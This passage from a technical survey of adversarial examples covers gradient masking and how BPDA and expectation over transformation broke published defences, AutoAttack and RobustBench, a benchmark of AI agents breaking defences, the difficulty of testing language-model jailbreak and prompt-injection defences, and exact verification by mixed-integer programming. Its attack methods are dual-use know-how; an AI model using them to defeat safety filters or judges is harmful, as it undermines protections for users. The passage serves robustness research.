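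*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used an artificial classification task in which the correct label could be calculated after any perturbation. A linear network compressed the evidence for k classes into m dimensions. When m was smaller than k, PGD's perturbations closely matched the best attack calculated from the overlaps between the classes' directions in that space (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). When m equalled k, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

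How often attacks transferred between separately trained networks depended on the training data. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, and compared each successful attack's effect on the other classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded on the network with the ten-dimensional layer, so overlap in that layer cannot be the main explanation for them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this test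 does not examine features in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

### How the accounts compare

| Account | Almost every input | Linear models | Noise rarely works | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense pockets | Assumed | No | Yes | No |
| Linearity | Yes, but also predicts it where there are none | Yes | Yes | Only if networks learn similar weights |
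| Boundary tilting | Yes, if the boundary leans close to the data | Yes, including the exceptions | Yes | Only if networks tilt in the same directions |
| High-dimensional geometry | Proved for spheres, not for images | Yes, if they make errors | Yes | No |
| Non-robust features | Yes, if the network relies on them | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for bugs |
| Superposition | Yes, in small artificial networks | Not without a hidden layer | Yes | Yes, in small artificial networks |

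Several of these accounts can be true at the same time. A non-robust feature may be a direction in which the boundary tilts, and superposition may determine which features are easy to disturb. The non-robust features account has the best evidence from real images, because Ilyas and colleagues changed the training data and observed what networks learned from it. None of the accounts predicts how far a particular image is from its nearest adversarial example, so finding that distance still requires a search.

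## Testing defences with attacks, and how the tests failed

A heuristic attack that finds no adversarial example does not prove that none exists. Researchers nevertheless judged most defences by how often known attacks failed against them. Better attacks later removed much or all of the apparent robustness of many of these defences.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method can. Running several attacks helps, provided the tester combines the results image by image. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on 40 of 100 images, with 25 images in common. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they fool 55 images, so the true figure is at most 45%.

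### How a defence can hide its gradient

A defence masks its gradient when adversarial examples still exist but an attacker can no longer find them by following the gradient. Defensive distillation and training on FGSM images both had this effect. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, and distinguish three forms.

| Form | Cause | Countermeasure |
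|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step with no usable slope, such as rounding, or numerical errors | Replace the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic gradients | Random changes to the image or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A long chain of computations, such as a network applied repeatedly to its own output | Search over different variables, or approximate the whole chain |

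Test results can reveal gradient masking. A white-box attack that works properly should beat a black-box attack, and many small steps should beat one large step. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none. A larger budget should produce more successes, and with a large enough budget every attack should succeed. Under L∞, for example, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a classifier with ten equally common classes cannot be right more than 10% of the time. If the reported accuracy at that budget is higher, the attack is not working properly.

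### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partially, within the budgets the original papers set.

One of the six was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the pixel is brighter than k/10, so a value of 0.69 becomes 1111110000. The designers wanted to break the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. As the pixel brightens from 0.69, the row stays the same until the value passes 0.7, when the seventh entry jumps from 0 to 1. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the attacker can't use ordinary backpropagation to find which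 way to change the pixel.

The new attack used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It computes the network's output with the real encoding, but when it computes the gradient, it replaces entry k with max(x − k/10, 0), which has a slope of 1 wherever the pixel x is above k/10. For the pixel at 0.69, the estimated gradient is the sum of the loss's slopes with respect to the first six entries. If those slopes are 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.1, they sum to 0.6 and the attack brightens the pixel.

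This estimate is crude because it ignores the seventh entry, the only one that a little brightening would change. Athalye and colleagues found that such inexact gradients still work, though the attack may need more steps. Using the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective, because the attack then targeted a different network.

Under the designers' own attack, the encoded network kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. BPDA reduced this to 0%, and to 1% with half the budget. When the designers added adversarial training, they measured 80%, but BPDA reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%, so the encoding made the network less robust, probably because the network had trained against a weak attack. The designers' results were already a sign that their white-box attack was weak,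 because images made for another network lowered the accuracy to 67%, below the 80% that remained under the white-box attack.

BPDA is even simpler when a defence only cleans the image, for example by JPEG compression. Since the cleaned image looks much like the original, the attacker can treat the cleaning step as if it changed nothing and use the network's gradient at the cleaned image.

Defences that used randomness had to be attacked with a different method. One ImageNet defence resized each photograph to a random size and padded it with zeros at a random position, giving about 12,500 possible combinations. Its designers tested it against a small fixed set of combinations and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation, a method first developed for photographs of physical objects, draws a new sample of combinations at each step instead of covering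 them all. This attack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten tries.

The table compares the designers' figures with the new ones for four of the defences.

| Defence | Data | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
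| Image cleaning (strongest versions) | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, to move each input towards a more probable image before classifying it. Defense-GAN works in a similar way, and it was the one defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partially. They found adversarial examples among the images that its generative model can produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave these images unchanged and so fail. The real version searches imperfectly for the closest image the model can produce, which disturbs the perturbation, and the best attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time.

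The two methods that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The network from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and the attacks did not disprove their claims about it. The other kept only 15% at half that budget.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by a tester who knows how that defence works. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether the change had made the results reliable. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and circumvented all of them. Most were no more robust than a baseline network.

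The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that broke some earlier defence and had not adjusted it to their own. Others had attacked every part of a complicated defence when only one or two parts mattered.

Tramèr and colleagues identified a problem with the loss function in five of the thirteen cases. Even an attack that always finds the image with the highest loss will fail if the defence handles that image correctly. They looked for losses where a higher value always means a stronger attack. For several defences that detect and reject adversarial examples, they picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the image under attack until both produced similar activations in an inner layer. The detector then has little basis for rejecting one and accepting the other.

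One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, was designed to mask the gradient. In each layer it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, outputs of 2.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.3 become 2.0, 1.1, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 1.2, the next layer instead receives 2.0, 0, 1.2 and 0, which is a very different input. These jumps make the gradient at an image a poor guide to how the network responds to similar images. They do not stop an attacker who searches without gradients, and Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying black-box attacks on such defences even when the weights are available.

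They also warn against relying on adversarial training to make up for a weak defence. Many papers claimed that their defence worked best when combined with it, but many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. As with training on FGSM images, the network doesn't learn to resist adversarial examples that the attack used in training fails to find.

### AutoAttack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. But a tester can automate a much better minimum standard. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

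- Auto-PGD (APGD) with cross-entropy loss
- APGD with a new loss based on logits, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits
- the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), aimed at nine wrong classes in the same way
- Square Attack, the random search described earlier, with 5,000 queries

APGD removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and adds momentum. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. It does the same if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. The search therefore explores widely at first and later makes small adjustments near the best image.

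The new loss corrects a weakness of cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes when the logits are large. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The bracket above the line is the margin. For the cat picture with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, DLR is −1.0/1.9, or −0.53. If the network multiplies all its logits by 100, the margin grows from 1 to 100 but DLR is still −0.53. A defence can't weaken this loss just by rescaling its logits. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which replaces the highest wrong logit with that of the target class and changes the denominator slightly.

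One CIFAR-10 network was 81.3% accurate on clean images. APGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.7%, while APGD with the targeted DLR loss lowered it to 41.2%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, excluding defences that use randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than that of the original test, which used 180 restarts of PGD and far more computation. Some of the papers had reported figures that were too high even though they had tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues fell by only three points, from 47.0% to 44.0%, and the most robust networks used variations on adversarial training.

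Using four different attacks mattered because each sometimes failed badly. On the k-winners-take-all network, which had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, FAB found no adversarial examples. Square Attack alone lowered the accuracy to 20.4%, and all four attacks together to 18.5%. Across all the networks, APGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind the best single attack, while APGD with DLR was at most 12 behind.

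### The RobustBench leaderboard

A shared test made it possible to rank defences, and the RobustBench leaderboard began ranking them in 2020. RobustBench excludes defences that generally have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop on each input, because these features often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. These exclusions closely match the three forms of obfuscated gradients.

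Because AutoAttack is a fixed test, designers may produce defences that happen to resist it but no other attack. *RobustBench* therefore also invites adaptive attacks from outside researchers, and its leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each network.

The top of the CIFAR-10 table shows why this is necessary. Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the most robust network is an AutoAttack result for a network using MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. An adapted attack, combining APGD with BPDA, lowered it to 73.10%. In April 2026, RobustBench therefore ranked it second, behind the network it was built from, by Bartoldson and colleagues, at 73.71%. The apparent improvement from MeanSparse also disappeared on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists a MeanSparse network at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted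 attack.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports an L∞ robust accuracy of 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, for a network with a billion parameters adversarially trained on a billion images. Four years earlier, Croce and Hein had measured 27.6% on the one ImageNet network in their L∞ tests.

### Giving the job to AI agents

If every defence needs its own attack, the time of a few experts limits testing. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents, language models that can write and run code, could do this work. They started from nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a research archive over ten years and narrowed them to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours of effort, so the benchmark uses 51 working implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified defences from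 an online course.

The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the standard budget. The attack succeeds if the defence's accuracy on these images falls below half its original level. Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four stages: run the defence, obtain a gradient, take one FGSM step, and extend this to a full iterative attack. The best agent in their first tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11, a success rate of 21%.

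Many of the failures had the same cause as those of human testers. When a defence contained a step with no gradient, the agent often could not find a good substitute. In one case it wrote a replacement gradient that returned the sum of the pixels, which was not zero but gave the attack no useful direction. When an attack stalled because of an obfuscated gradient, the agent never identified a remedy. Old software was another obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the TensorFlow library.

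The version Carlini and colleagues presented at a conference in July 2025 has higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and a combination of agents broke 37%. The same combination broke 87% of the course exercises, so success on tidy code was a poor predictor of success on ordinary research code. Much better models are now available, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do.

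Breaking one of these implementations does not always refute the published defence, because Carlini and colleagues sometimes used simplified versions or suboptimal settings. Still, an unusual advantage of the benchmark is that anyone can check a successful attack by running the network on the images.

### Why language models are harder to test

That advantage mostly disappears for large language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field has moved from one unsolved problem to others that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Because people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful, researchers often leave that judgement to another language model. This judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and an attacker may be able to fool it too. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly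 while letting through the harmful answers that the judge also misses.

Automated attacks are also weaker against language models than against image classifiers, where they find worse cases than people do. When Rando and colleagues made their argument, people still found the strongest attacks on language models, so defenders had no reliable automatic test. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defences meant to protect AI agents from instructions hidden in documents and web pages. It likewise found that many results held only against fixed attacks, although some defences built into the surrounding system also withstood adaptive ones.

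Rando and colleagues consider several objections. One is that small perturbations were always an artificial problem, and that progress is slower now because researchers are working on real ones. Another is that newer models are plainly harder to attack. They accept that typical attacks now fail more often, but argue that the worst case has hardly improved, since most models still produce harmful answers under a determined attack. They do not object to demonstrating attacks on real products, but for scientific progress they recommend narrower problems with formal definitions, such as the earlier problem of small perturbations to images.

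### The case for proofs

A formal definition makes it possible to test a defence with a proof instead of an attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the history of defences as a persistent cycle of proposals and breaks, and finds that no defence yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability. Such a proof, called a certificate, ends the cycle for the images it covers, because it holds against every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented. According to Croce and Hein, networks with certificates were still less robust in 2020 than adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

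On MNIST, the network that best resisted AutoAttack had been trained to make its robustness easier to prove. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, and a verification method proved that no attack within that budget could reduce it below 93.32%. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between these two figures, which differ by 64 of the 10,000 test images.

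## Finding the nearest adversarial example exactly with mixed-integer programming

Proving that an image has no adversarial example within a budget requires accounting for infinitely many permitted images. This is possible for ReLU networks because, once training has fixed the weights, each neuron applies one of two linear rules, and a variable restricted to 0 or 1 can represent which one. Finding the nearest adversarial example then becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

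General-purpose MILP solvers are well developed and return a proof of optimality along with the solution. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes this approach as sound, meaning that whatever it certifies is true, and complete, meaning that it settles every case if it has enough time.

### An example that defeats simple attacks

Take an image with a single pixel x, whose original value is 0.5, and a network whose margin is

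m(x) = 0.2 − (x − 0.5) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.6) − 4·ReLU(0.4 − x).

At 0.5 the margin is 0.2, and it falls as the pixel brightens. With a budget of 0.3, FGSM takes one step to 0.8, where the margin is 0.3, so the attack fails. PGD with small steps from 0.5 stalls at 0.6, where the margin is 0.1 and rises in both directions. If PGD starts at a random point in the permitted range, it succeeds only when that point is below 0.4, which happens one time in three.

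### Turning a ReLU into constraints

Let s be the weighted sum that a neuron receives, and let y = ReLU(s) be its output. Suppose that s always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Tjeng and colleagues represent the neuron with five conditions:

y ≥ s, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ s − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

If a = 0, the third condition becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 forces y to be 0. The first condition then requires s to be zero or negative, so the neuron is off. The fourth condition becomes y ≤ s − l, which has no effect because s is never below l.

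If a = 1, the fourth condition becomes y ≤ s, which together with y ≥ s gives y = s. The second condition then requires s ≥ 0, so the neuron is on. The third becomes y ≤ u, which has no effect. The five conditions therefore allow exactly the values that a ReLU can produce.

In the one-pixel example, let p and q be the outputs of the two ReLUs, and let a and b be their binary variables. The pixel lies between 0 and 1, so both x − 0.6 and 0.4 − x lie between −0.6 and 0.4. The full problem is:

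```
minimise d, subject to:
    d ≥ x − 0.5,   d ≥ 0.5 − x,   0 ≤ x ≤ 1
    0.7 − x + 2p − 4q ≤ 0
    p ≥ x − 0.6,   p ≥ 0,   p ≤ 0.4a,   p ≤ x − 0.6 + 0.6(1 − a)
    q ≥ 0.4 − x,   q ≥ 0,   q ≤ 0.4b,   q ≤ 0.4 − x + 0.6(1 − b)
    a and b are each 0 or 1
```

The first line of constraints makes d the distance from the original value, and the second requires the margin to be zero or negative. Linear programs don't allow strict inequalities, so the solution lies exactly on the decision boundary, and any further step in the same direction changes the label.

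With two binaries there are only four cases to check.

| a | b | Pixel values | Margin | Nearest point with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.7 − x | None, since the margin is at least 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 to 1 | x − 0.5 | None, since the margin is at least 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 3x − 0.9 | 0.3, at a distance of 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | None | – | – |

The minimum distortion is therefore exactly 0.2. The margin is linear within each case, so a linear program can find the best point without risk of stopping at a local optimum.

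### Other layers, labels and norms

Convolution and average-pooling are weighted sums, so they need no binaries, and neither do the shortcut connections in residual networks. Max-pooling over the values s₁, …, sₘ needs one binary for each value:

y ≥ sᵢ, y ≤ sᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)(Uᵢ − lᵢ), Σ aᵢ = 1,

where lᵢ is the lower bound on sᵢ and Uᵢ is the highest upper bound among the other values. Exactly one binary equals 1, and the conditions force y to equal the value it belongs to. For every other value, the second condition only limits y to a number that is at least Uᵢ, so it has no effect. If the upper bound on one value is below the lower bound on another, it can never be the largest, and the solver can ignore it.

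A targeted attack requires the target's logit to be at least as large as every other logit, which takes one linear constraint per class. An untargeted attack compares the correct logit with the largest wrong one, and the max-pooling conditions can represent that maximum. Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, suggest instead computing ReLU(zᵢ − z_y) for every wrong class i, where y is the correct class, and requiring the sum to exceed a small positive number. The softmax is not piecewise linear, but we can omit it because it never changes which class has the highest score.

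The objective depends on the norm. For L∞, the solver minimises a single variable t, with t ≥ δᵢ and t ≥ −δᵢ for every pixel i. For L1, each pixel has its own variable dᵢ, with dᵢ ≥ δᵢ and dᵢ ≥ −δᵢ, and the solver minimises their sum. At the minimum, t equals the largest absolute change and each dᵢ equals |δᵢ|. L2 makes the objective quadratic, so it requires a solver that handles mixed-integer quadratic programs. None of these norms requires extra binary variables.

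### Branch and bound

Checking every combination of binaries is hopeless for a real network, because each additional neuron doubles the number of combinations. MILP solvers instead use branch and bound, which can rule out many combinations at once:

1. Relax the problem by letting every binary take any value between 0 and 1, and solve the resulting linear program. Its solution is a lower bound on the minimum distortion, because the relaxed problem permits everything that the original permits.
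2. If every binary in the solution is 0 or 1, the solution is a real adversarial example, and its distance is an upper bound.
3. Otherwise choose a binary with a fractional value and split the problem in two, fixing the binary at 0 in one half and at 1 in the other.
4. Solve the relaxation of each half. Discard a half if it has no solution, or if its lower bound is no better than the distance of the best adversarial example found so far.
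5. Keep splitting the remaining parts until the lowest of their lower bounds equals the distance of the best adversarial example.

When the two numbers are equal, the search has proved that this example is the nearest, because every permitted image belongs to one of the parts and no part can contain a closer adversarial example.

In the one-pixel problem, the first relaxation is uninformative. The second ReLU is off at the original value of 0.5, so q should be 0. But with b = 0.5, the constraints allow q to be as high as 0.2, which would make the margin −0.6. The relaxed problem therefore has a solution at distance 0.

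The solver then splits on b. With b = 0 the pixel must be at least 0.4, where the margin is never below 0.1, so the solver discards this half. With b = 1 the pixel is at most 0.4, and the nearest solution is x = 0.3 with a = 0. This is a real adversarial example at distance 0.2, which is also the lower bound for the only remaining half, so the search ends after three linear programs without splitting on a.

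A solver that runs out of time still returns lower and upper bounds on the minimum distance, so the user knows how far the best example found could be from optimal. Any adversarial example can provide the upper bound, including one from PGD, so a heuristic attack can let the solver discard parts of the problem earlier.

For a fixed budget, the solver minimises the margin instead of the distance. Only the sign of the minimum matters, so the solver can stop as soon as it finds an image with a negative margin, which is an adversarial example, or a positive lower bound on the margin, which certifies that no adversarial example exists within the budget.

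The solver can split the range of an input instead of a neuron. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) found in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that splitting on inputs works well for small networks with few inputs but often fails for larger ones, where most of the possible splits are on neurons.

### Why the bounds on each neuron matter

The encoding is correct for any valid bounds l and u, but the relaxation is much more accurate when they are tight. If a is free to take any value between 0 and 1, a neuron's output can lie anywhere in the triangle between the ReLU's graph and the line

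y = u(s − l) / (u − l),

which joins the two ends of the graph. Tighter bounds make the triangle smaller.

Suppose the budget in the one-pixel example is 0.15, so the pixel lies between 0.35 and 0.65. The inputs of both ReLUs then lie between −0.25 and 0.05. The line for the second ReLU limits q to at most 0.05 × (0.4 − x + 0.25) / 0.3, or (0.65 − x)/6. The relaxed margin is lowest at x = 0.6 with p = 0, where it is

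0.1 − 4 × 0.05/6 ≈ 0.067.

The true minimum margin is 0.1. The relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.067, which is also positive. This proves that no adversarial example exists within 0.15, so the solver doesn't have to branch.

At a budget of 0.3, the inputs lie between −0.4 and 0.2. The relaxed margin is lowest at x = 0.2, where it and the true margin are both −0.3. The first linear program therefore finds the adversarial example that FGSM missed.

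The cheapest way to compute bounds is interval arithmetic, which goes through the network one layer at a time. The lower bound on a weighted sum combines the lower bounds of the inputs with positive weights and the upper bounds of the inputs with negative weights. This is exact for the first layer, where the pixels vary independently, but in later layers it can combine values that never occur together. Applied to the margin at a budget of 0.15, it gives

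0.7 − 0.65 + 2 × 0 − 4 × 0.05 = −0.15,

which certifies nothing. The calculation assumes that x is 0.65 and q is 0.05, but q reaches 0.05 only when x is 0.35.

A linear program gives tighter bounds because it accounts for these connections. The solver maximises and then minimises each neuron's input, subject to the relaxed constraints of all the earlier layers. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) points out that this takes two linear programs per neuron, which requires a lot of computation for deep and wide networks.

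Good bounds can also eliminate binaries. If u is zero or negative, the neuron is always off and outputs 0. If l is zero or positive, it is always on and outputs s. Researchers call such neurons stable. With a budget of 0.1 or less, both ReLUs in the example are always off, so the margin is 0.7 − x and no binaries remain. Smaller budgets usually make the problem easier because more neurons are stable.

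Even the best bounds on s leave some slack in the relaxed constraints, because they don't account for which inputs produced s. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) from two pixels between 0 and 1. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, its output is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow 0.25. Adding the constraint y ≤ 0.5x₂, which holds for every pair of pixels, removes this error. Constraints of this kind made the solver orders of magnitude faster on MNIST networks.

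### Fischetti and Jo's attack

Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, were among the first to use this approach to construct adversarial examples. They argue that it suits attacks much better than training. During training the weights are also variables, so the constraints contain products of weights and neuron outputs and are no longer linear. A proven optimum would also be undesirable, because weights that fit the training images as closely as possible tend to do worse on new ones. In an attack the weights are fixed, and the attacker wants a solution that exploits every peculiarity of the network.

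They trained small networks on MNIST and looked for the nearest image, in L1 distance, that the network would classify as a chosen wrong digit. The target was the true digit plus five, modulo 10, so the target for a 0 was 5 and the target for a 6 was 1. They also required the target's activation in the final layer to be at least 20% larger than every other activation.

Changing two or three well-chosen pixels was often enough to cause a misclassification. When they added a constraint that no pixel could change by more than 0.2, the solver found examples that changed more pixels by smaller amounts. They consider the ability to add any linear condition on the image or the activations, without designing a new algorithm, a major advantage over earlier attacks. An attacker can also limit the number of changed pixels, which takes one extra binary variable per pixel.

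Fischetti and Jo tightened the bounds by solving two small MILPs for each neuron, each covering only the layers before that neuron. They allowed up to five minutes for each bound. The bounds hold for every possible image, so they can be reused for any attack on the same network. The table compares the attack with and without the tightened bounds, using 100 runs per network and a limit of 300 seconds per run. The times exclude computing the bounds, and a run that reached the limit counts as 300 seconds.

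| ReLUs in each layer | Total ReLUs | Solved, basic | Solved, tightened | Mean time, basic | Mean time, tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 s | 0.6 s |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 48 | 97% | 100% | 48 s | 7.5 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8 | 46 | 64% | 100% | 159 s | 12 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8, 8 | 54 | 24% | 98% | 263 s | 44 s |
| 20, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 70 | 7% | 67% | 291 s | 171 s |

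Tightening raised the share of runs solved on the largest network from 7% to 67%. Although 70 ReLUs allow up to 2⁷⁰ combinations, the tightened search examined only about 77,000 subproblems per run on average. Difficulty depends on more than the number of ReLUs. For the basic version, the network with layers of 20, 10, 8 and 8 was harder than the one with six layers of 8, although it has two fewer ReLUs.

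These networks are tiny and have a test accuracy of 93% to 96%. Solving time grew quickly with network size, and networks with 104 and 186 ReLUs took an hour or more. For such cases, Fischetti and Jo suggest heuristics, possibly ones that solve restricted versions of the MILP.

Gambella and colleagues criticise the conditions on the final layer for restricting the search for adversarial examples. An image that the network assigns to the target class with a lead of less than 20% is still misclassified, but the solver must reject it. The optimum is therefore only an upper bound on the minimum distortion for that target. Since the attack targets only one of the nine wrong classes, the minimum over all of them may be even smaller.

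In the one-pixel example, requiring a margin of −0.1 or less moves the solution from 0.3 to about 0.267, so the reported distance rises from 0.2 to 0.233. With a budget of 0.22, the solver would correctly prove that no image meets this stricter condition, even though an adversarial example exists. A proof that the problem has no solution is a certificate only if the problem includes every misclassified image.

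Gambella and colleagues add that the formulation does not guarantee an adversarial solution. They do not say why, but one possible reason is that the model, as written, applies a ReLU to the final layer too. If all ten outputs are zero, the condition that the target's activation be 20% larger than the others holds trivially, because 0 ≥ 1.2 × 0. Dropping the 20% condition and using the logits before any ReLU would avoid both problems.

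### Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake's faster method

Tjeng and colleagues made the approach fast enough for much larger networks. They count an input as misclassified without requiring the wrong class to lead by a set margin, so their solver finds the true minimum distortion. Three changes account for most of the speedup.

The first change is to compute the neurons' bounds over the images within the budget rather than over all possible images. The second is to use separate lower and upper bounds for each neuron. Several earlier methods used a single number M, the larger of −l and u, and assumed only that s lies between −M and M. The table shows how both changes affect the relaxed margin in the one-pixel example at a budget of 0.15.

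| Bounds used in the relaxation | Range assumed for each ReLU's input | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| All pixel values from 0 to 1 | −0.6 to 0.4 | −0.69 |
| Pixel values within the budget, one number M | −0.25 to 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Pixel values within the budget, separate bounds | −0.25 to 0.05 | 0.067 |

Only the last relaxation certifies the image without branching. In a deep network the differences accumulate, because loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in all later layers.

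The third change, progressive tightening, avoids unnecessary work. The method first bounds each neuron with interval arithmetic. If these bounds prove the neuron stable, more precise ones would add nothing, so the method solves linear programs only for neurons whose state is still uncertain.

Tjeng and colleagues tested each change by removing it and measuring the mean solve time per image. For each MNIST test image, the solver had to determine whether an adversarial example existed within an L∞ budget of 0.1. The network was convolutional, with 4,804 ReLUs, and its training was designed to make robustness easier to prove.

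| Version | Computing bounds | Solving the MILP | Total | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 0% |
| Without progressive tightening | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 0% |
| Bounds for all possible images | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 0.47% |
| One number M per neuron | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 3.0% |

The third row excludes 3,593 seconds spent once on bounds that apply to every image. Using a single number M made the method about 1,300 times slower, and ignoring the budget when computing bounds made it about 16 times slower. Fischetti and Jo used separate bounds but used the same ones for every image, so Tjeng and colleagues expect their method to be at least ten times faster. They could not test this directly because Fischetti and Jo's code was not public.

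The full method spends nearly all its time computing the bounds, and the MILP that remains is often trivial to solve. More than 95% of the images needed no branching, because on average only 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs were not provably stable. The bounds also ruled out between six and seven of the nine wrong labels before the main search began.

How a network was trained can therefore matter more than its size. A second network with the same architecture, trained on PGD images, had 546 possibly unstable ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image. A residual network for CIFAR-10 had 107,496 ReLUs, but only 1,906 were possibly unstable. It took 15 seconds per image, and the solver reached its 1,200-second limit on 0.31% of them. However, that network misclassified 73% of unperturbed test images, so the result doesn't show that the method can verify an accurate network of that size.

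The method took about ten hours on eight processors to determine whether the 4,804-ReLU network was robust on each test image. The network was one of the first MNIST classifiers whose exact robust accuracy under L∞ was known.

The choice of solver also affects the speed. The figures above come from Gurobi, a commercial solver. On the same task, the mean time rose from 3.5 seconds with Gurobi to 19 seconds with Cbc and 36 seconds with GLPK, both of which are free. With GLPK, almost 4% of the images also timed out.

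Exact solutions also show how far the faster certification methods underestimate a network's robustness. On two small networks with ordinary training, Tjeng and colleagues compared the true minimum distortion with lower bounds from methods that use relaxations without branching. Under L∞, the best of these bounds was less than half the true value. A network that resisted every perturbation up to 0.1 would be certified only up to about 0.05.

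### Reluplex and later verifiers

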